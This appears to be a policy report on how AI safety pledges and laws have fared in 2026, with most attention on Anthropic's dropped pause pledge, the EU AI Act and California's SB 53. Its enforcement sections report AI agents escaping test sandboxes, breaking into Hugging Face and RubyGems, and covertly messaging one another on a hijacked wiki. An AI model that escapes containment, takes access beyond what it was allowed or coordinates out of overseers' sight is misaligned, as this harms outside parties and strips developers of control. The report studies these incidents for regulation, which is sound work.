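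Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it often could not tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models appear before such studies finish. Governments had been slow to act on safety and were now more interested in competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and the research organisation RAND described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

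According to the new policy, if Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word, and some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Defenders answer that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might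 do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, already had a low opinion of the policy because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots were already doing. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and later came to agree with it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also thought that if the problem was a lack of collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

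Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. The company says that it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it was responding to the prospect that the promise might stop its business, not to one dangerous model that it badly wanted to sell. It kept the same framework's weapons filters and other safeguards, which it had switched on in May 2025 and could afford on its own "at reasonable costs".

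The criticism returned in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and said the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers' main charges included the loss of the promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

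Anthropic explained the February change in a long public post, so "quietly" is a poor description of it. The number of signatures is also weak evidence about the pause in particular. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and he is unlikely to regret the loss of a promise to stop. The share sale may matter more. It raised over $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and having so many new shareholders would presumably make it even harder for the company to pause alone.

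### The calls for a slowdown

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise, its chief executive, Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees about how to slow the whole industry. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed (Fortune, 2026). The letter said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later and did not ask for one now. They also did not commit to changing anything they were doing themselves.

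On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common pace that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not see this as a replacement for law, but they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act and that a voluntary agreement might be quicker. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in coding and cybersecurity.

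Nine days later Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, soon agreed in social media posts (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

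There is little sign that this agreement changed what the companies did. The executives endorsed a slower pace but did not jointly set a speed, a starting date or a way to check on one another. The White House accord of the same month set no speed limit either. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the 8 July version of its scaling policy as current, so it had not written a slower pace into its own rules. In October Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, explained why a draft bill it had circulated in Congress left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language". Amodei outlined legislation in November.

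Axios reported that OpenAI did pause parts of its work on frontier models after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But that was before the September calls, and the cause was an accident in its own laboratory, not a promise. Twelve weeks is a short time to judge the calls, and a developer might train its next model more slowly without announcing it. Still, a company that had made a real sacrifice would have good reason to say so, if only to put pressure on its rivals.

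### Did it help to sign together?

The companies that cooperated most did score best on the White House commitments. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that joined in September. Forum membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep such commitments. But its members include the largest developers, which have plenty of staff to write public reports, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' business better.

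Signing together seems to have helped very little when promises required large sacrifices. In an assurance game, a joint promise could be enough to make every company hold back, but only if each can check whether the others are keeping it. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments along with its main competitors, but less than two years later it still did not trust those companies to match its safeguards.

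Developers actually made these promises, so what happened to them is better evidence about how legal restrictions will fare than the disappearance of boxing is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has a 90 percent chance of dropping a promise that is expensive to keep if binding restrictions are going to collapse, and a 60 percent chance if they are going to last. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and someone who started at 50 percent should now put the chance of collapse at 60 percent. That ten-point shift is larger than the two-point shift from boxing, but still small.

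Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause are more informative than the decision itself. A law that bound every developer would address the fear of falling behind, at least among companies within its reach. But a regulator enforcing a limit on dangerous capabilities would get the same ambiguous test results, and a company with a valuable model would argue that the model fell just below the limit. A law also could not make an impossible security standard achievable, though a government could contribute expertise that companies lack. The political climate that Anthropic complained about is a reason to doubt that legislators will pass a strict law soon, but it is much weaker evidence about how long such a law would last. Some governments have already made safety frameworks compulsory.

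## How have voluntary norms fared once they became law?

Legislators often take a precaution that an industry or profession already follows and penalize those who ignore it. Such laws test the usefulness argument better than boxing does, because the restricted activity is about as profitable just after the law takes effect as it was just before. If companies then behave differently, the threat of punishment is a likely reason.

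Voluntary norms become law in a fairly regular sequence. An industry loses the public's trust after an accident or after experts announce a danger. It writes a code of conduct to win back that trust and, often, to avoid government regulation. A government then puts parts of the code into law, gives someone the power to check compliance and punish violations, and adjusts the rules with experience. But hardly anyone measures behaviour at every stage.

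### Chemical factories

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Jennifer Nash, who studies industry codes, notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. The main American chemical association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

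The code contained more than 100 management practices but no real penalties. The association's roughly 180 member companies assessed their own progress each year without having to get the results verified by an outsider, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. A board member called it a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies also set their own targets, so one that had promised "ongoing reduction" of waste could in principle comply by using less office paper.

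King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care code worked. They weighted the toxic emissions that factories reported to the federal government by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme.

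Membership may have given bad performers cover, because it made companies look alike to outsiders. King and Lenox are cautious about the finding that members did worse, because it is not statistically significant once they allow for permanent differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. But King and Lenox found no sign that the code helped.

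While the association was drafting its code, Congress was considering amendments to the Clean Air Act. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note that Responsible Care has much in common with what became Section 112(r), which requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, identify how a catastrophic accident might happen, and carry out a plan to prevent one. The comparison includes no measurement of Section 112(r)'s effects. The emissions study is therefore good evidence that a norm without penalties can fail, but only indirect evidence that penalties would have saved it. The American nuclear industry provides slightly more evidence about penalties, since its association had twice given its own safety assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

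### A rule that biologists outgrew

The guidelines on recombinant DNA from the 1975 Asilomar conference began as a voluntary norm. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued rules that built on them and made compliance a condition of its grants. The agency punished violators, including Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost some of his funding after treating two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the approvals he needed. The rules did not cover companies that took no federal money, and Congress never passed the bills that would have covered them.

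The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA research in 1978 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. Its main reason was that years of laboratory work had not turned up the dangers people feared in 1974. The technique was also becoming very valuable, and American regulators approved human insulin made with it in 1982, so someone could cite the relaxation as evidence that usefulness defeats every restriction. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, because many of the scientists who judged the danger also wanted to do the experiments. But rules for the riskier work still exist, and a law has not failed if it is loosened because its subject turns out to be safer.

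Legislatures could relax rules on AI in the same way, but only if the evidence were reassuring. The break-ins of July 2026 were not reassuring, so a legislature that relaxed its rules on AI agents after them would need some other reason.

### Leaving a code and leaving a law

Twitter, now X, left the European Union's voluntary code of practice on disinformation in May 2023, but it could not opt out of the Digital Services Act, a law whose duties for the largest online platforms took effect that August. Within months, as Christoph recounts, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over suspected failures in content moderation and transparency, and it later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these proceedings produced a fine in the first year, but the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

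Christoph believes platforms took the law more seriously after seeing the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings. This is plausible, but it is an observer's impression rather than a measurement of what the platforms removed or disclosed.

Codes of conduct are still voluntary under the Act, but platforms can no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing to sign one. According to the think tank interface, platforms that sign must undergo independent audits, while those that do not must prove that they meet an equivalent standard. The EU used a similar design for AI.

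### Safety frameworks in European law

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to untested legal requirements for the most general AI models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The EU's 2024 AI Act combines the two approaches. It sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing the "systemic" risks of the most capable models, and leaves the details to a code that companies may sign. Developers had good reason to take part, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if nobody had produced an adequate code.

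The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society and governments participated. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which must supply the AI Office with the kind of safety framework that developers promised in Seoul. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, called the Code the first major attempt to turn general principles of AI safety into enforceable measures, and expected its success to depend on whether the EU had the will and the staff to enforce it.

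Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies had signed the EU's AI Code of Practice by 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to The Decoder. No Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

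Signing the Code makes it simpler to prove compliance with the Act. The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it promised that during the first year it would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission (2025) suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's to find any gaps, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it then has to prove compliance by other means too. Meta could refuse to sign the Code without penalty, just as any developer could refuse to isolate its AI, but it had to meet the Act's duties if it offered its models in Europe.

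The EU has already relaxed another part of the AI Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. When the Commission proposed a delay in 2025, it made the new date depend on whether technical standards and the arrangements for checking products were ready. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, probably in part because their developers already had a finished code to follow and several had written safety frameworks before the law required them.

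### California's version

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cited the companies' own promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit as grounds for public reporting. But companies followed this norm unevenly. An index cited in the report gave developers average scores of only 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society.

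Newsom signed the resulting law in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is frank about its origins. One of its findings is that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law obliges a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to do the following:

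- write and publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- comply with that framework, and make no materially false statement about doing so
- summarise its risk assessments, and any outside evaluators' part in them, when it releases a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who reveal serious dangers. The state can seek a civil penalty for violations.

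*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that a detailed law may entrench bad policy, but waiting to legislate may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what companies claim. The resulting evidence can then support stricter laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

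Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. Their team had close ties to the people it wrote about. One writer now works for Anthropic, another for the California office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser works for OpenAI. These ties are no reason to reject the argument, but such a group was unlikely to find the law's whole design misguided.

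A law that holds companies to their own safety frameworks depends on how much those frameworks commit them to. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Promises worded this loosely are hard to break, so it is hard to punish a company for breaking them.

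The scores measure what companies' documents say rather than what the companies do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 percent. A legislator could therefore require three times as much as the typical framework contained while demanding only what at least one developer had already promised.

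### Easy pieces

Even if developers comply almost perfectly with SB 53, that will not prove they would comply with a law requiring isolation. Scholars of international relations debated a similar question about treaties in the 1990s. Many had noticed that countries mostly obey their treaties with very little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was unimportant.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered with a story about a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and 15 in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that her own orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments likewise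 choose which treaties to sign, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect people to break.

The important factor is an agreement's *depth*, or how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent can survive if each country threatens two rounds of retaliation against cheating. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

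The AI rules vary in depth from one duty to the next.

| Precaution | In the company frameworks of 2025 | In the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | All 12 companies had done so | SB 53 makes large developers publish one and keep to it |
| Explaining changes | Some companies weakened theirs without clear justification | SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days |
| Internal checks on risk decisions | Seven of 12 companies scored zero for internal audit | The EU Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risk |
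| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Often optional | SB 53 contains no general duty to pause |

Compliance with the first row would be almost no evidence of restraint. The third row is a better test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces those duties to practice in other safety-critical industries, and most AI companies had little like them in their frameworks. However, these duties change how a company is organised, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a popular product.

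SB 53 became easier to comply with as it moved through the legislature. A mid-2025 version would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe how they approach outside assessment. Without audits, the rate of compliance is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

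But a rule that is shallow when it passes can become deep a few years later, because depth depends on what companies would do without the rule, and that can change. In 2024, a law requiring Anthropic to keep its promise to pause would have seemed to add nothing. By February 2026, when the company wanted to drop the promise, the same law would have been a severe restriction. Copying current practice into law can therefore matter a great deal if it stops companies from retreating later. SB 53 does little to stop them, because it holds a developer to its current framework but lets the developer rewrite it. A company can legally remove a promise to pause if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

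## Is the European Union's AI Act being obeyed and enforced?

Unlike California's law, the European Union's AI Act sets duties that a developer cannot rewrite, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to punish developers that neglect them. By 6 December 2026 the European Commission had announced no fine, no corrective order and no finding that a developer of general-purpose models had broken the Act. Developers have done only some of the paperwork that the Act requires, and there is no clear case yet of one giving up something profitable because of the Act.

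### What the Act requires

Article 53 imposes mainly disclosure duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these companies must document their models and share certain information with the authorities and with businesses that build on the models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material they used for training.

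Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which might cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by escaping human control. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article doesn't require developers to withhold any specific feature, but the duty to reduce risks could become a restriction if a developer can meet it only by withholding one.

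The Act's clearest restrictions are its bans, which have applied since February 2025. They forbid, among other things, AI systems that harmfully manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The leading developers earn most of their money from chatbots, coding tools and agents, so obeying the bans probably costs them little.

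The AI Office enforces the bans only for systems whose provider also made the underlying model and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce them for most other systems, so the AI Office's record is a poor guide to how well the bans work across the EU.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can increase the pressure on a developer of general-purpose models in steps:

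- It can formally request information, which the company must provide. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can repeat a request that a company ignores, and can then fine the company for not answering.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access.
- It can tell the developer to take specific measures to reduce a risk.
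- In the most serious cases, it can use the sanctions mentioned earlier: taking the model off the EU market, or a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A company can be fined for breaking the main rules, refusing to correct a problem or supplying incomplete information, but it also has rights of defence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the detailed procedure, in force since 10 August 2026, covers written replies to preliminary findings and access to the case file. A contested fine is therefore likely to take many months.

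### A year of duties without fines

Developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines. Just before the duties began, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision in this period was "very cooperative".

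The AI Office's approach was cooperative partly because it could not compel developers to give it access. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to access some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said access would become mandatory in August where necessary. The difficulty over Mythos is a small piece of evidence that legal force matters, because a regulator without it could examine only what developers chose to show.

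The AI Office is also small. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, and the unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. A unit of 36 can write to companies, but it would find it hard to test several companies' models thoroughly while preparing cases that could survive a legal challenge.

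### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. She did not name the recipients. Some developers received no questions about security because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

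The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Some had not published a summary of their training data, and others had not answered earlier, informal questions. Euractiv reports only a combined total for the two groups, so it is unclear how many developers lacked a summary. A missing summary is not always a breach, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

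Even so, many developers had published little or nothing about their training data a year after the duty began. A summary takes little work to write, but copyright owners could use a detailed one in a lawsuit, which may cost the developer far more than writing the summary did. That would help explain why compliance was so patchy.

The Commission's tone hardened after more reports of agents escaping from tests. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to put their house in order and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

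In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), one subject of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. So a regulator that can impose fines is now asking developers about isolation, which they had always been free to adopt or drop.

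On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company broke the law.

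### OpenAI's incident reports

The duty to report serious incidents is one of the few in the Act that outsiders can check, because they sometimes learn about incidents independently. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv, but Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

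OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which some of its AI systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site from which programmers download software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its systems were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office had received no report. The same article notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the omission looks bad but is not a proven violation.

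For two months in 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki, where they made about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways the company did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

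OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the wiki, but Regnier would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay". If it filed only after its public statement, it waited at least several weeks, which would be hard to call prompt.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki and did no measurable damage, so their behaviour fits neither category well. Yet a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know early about agents that secretly coordinate through someone else's website.

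Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A fine for late reporting also cannot make a company report agent behavior it has not noticed, and OpenAI's own monitoring missed the wiki.

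### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The break-ins happened while developers were testing their models, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it a stretch to say that an agent had entered service because it escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

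The Commission disagrees. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The Hugging Face hack affected customers in the EU.

The Commission made a broader claim in September, telling the journalist Joana Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). This reading is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory than to one that goes on sale, because once a model is on sale, regulators can ask how its developer handled the risks along the way. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation,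 built around the moment a product enters the market, and that lawyers have reached no consensus on the matter.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this gives the Commission only a weak argument, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test a model on Hugging Face. A stronger argument is that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, so the Commission might still have to show how much Sol contributed.

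If Scannell is right, the Act leaves isolation voluntary in testing, the one place where developers still commonly practise it. A company could also keep its most capable model for its own research without having any obligations to the AI Office for that model. If the Commission is right, a developer whose sandbox leaks could be fined even though it did not intend to connect the model to anything, which would give developers a reason to spend more on sandboxes.

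Other European laws might apply. Gori points to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Courts would then have to decide whether a developer need only say that it did not want its agent to escape, or whether they should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

### How fast did Europe enforce its earlier digital laws?

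Four months without a fine is normal for a European digital law. The table compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

| Law and company | Fines possible from | First fine on that company under the law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Google (France) | May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months |
| GDPR, Twitter (Ireland) | May 2018 | €450,000, December 2020 | 31 months |
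| Digital Services Act, X | August 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | None by 6 December 2026 | 4 months so far |

The Commission would issue its first fine under these rules in April 2027 if it moved as quickly as the French privacy regulator did against Google, or in November 2028 if it moved at the speed of the case against X. The later date is probably the better estimate for a new office interpreting a new law, because the French regulator was experienced and received complaints about Google within days of the GDPR taking effect.

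The early steps have been fairly quick. The Commission opened its formal case against X just under four months after the Digital Services Act began to bind large platforms. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would come four to six months after August 2026. However, the AI Act's duties had already applied for a year by then, so a critic could fairly count from August 2025 instead.

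A two-year delay would weaken enforcement more for AI than it did for social media. X was still much the same service when the Commission fined it, but a developer may replace a model several times in two years. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, expects providers to answer a complaint by saying they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. The Commission could still fine the company, but withdrawing a model from the market achieves little once its developer has retired it.

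### Paperwork and profit

Most of the evidence that developers are obeying the Act concerns documents. OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the AI Office's requests, and OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Companies evidently take the Act seriously enough to answer requests, but, as with other disclosure duties, this is weak evidence that they would obey a restriction.

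The evidence that the Act has changed what developers do is weaker. The Commission told Euractiv that it was assessing recent safety improvements at AI developers. But the developers had just suffered embarrassing break-ins, so they had good reasons to improve their security even without European oversight. Some companies have also withheld products from Europe, though possibly for reasons other than the AI Act.

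A case under the Digital Services Act shows what stronger evidence would look like. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because it feared the rewards would be addictive. TikTok suspended them in the EU within days, and in August it made a binding promise never to bring them back. It gave up a feature designed to attract users without the Commission having fined it. But the rewards were a small part of TikTok's business, whereas an AI developer might have to restrict its main product.

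Pandit suggests that regulators could require a developer to limit a model's internet access until the developer has solved a safety problem. That would be boxing imposed by law, at least temporarily, and it would be expensive for a company that sells agents. The Commission has not yet ordered such a limit. If it did, the developer's response would be much better evidence about the usefulness argument than incident reports are.

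No one can yet estimate how likely a violation is to be punished. In the earlier example of an early launch, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would deter the developer only if the chance of paying it exceeded about 5.6 percent. No fines had been issued after four months, but that is consistent with a chance well above 5.6 percent or close to zero. Developers also have to guess, and the first formal case will probably affect their guesses more than Regnier's warnings have.

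## What have California and other jurisdictions enforced so far?

By early December 2026, California's AI law, SB 53, had been in force for eleven months, and the state had announced no penalty under it. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its runaway agents, but he did so under much older consumer protection and public nuisance laws. At that point, the European Commission had not opened a formal case against any leading AI developer. Results elsewhere have varied widely. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy within about a day of a regulator's order, while almost none of the employers that researchers checked in New York City had published the audits required by a law on hiring algorithms.

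### Three similar state laws

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), every frontier model developer, whatever its revenue, must also report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a fine of that size could not deter a launch worth $50 million, although the fines for 50 separate violations could match the gain.

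Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or bodily injury, and cases where a model gets around its developer's controls through deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

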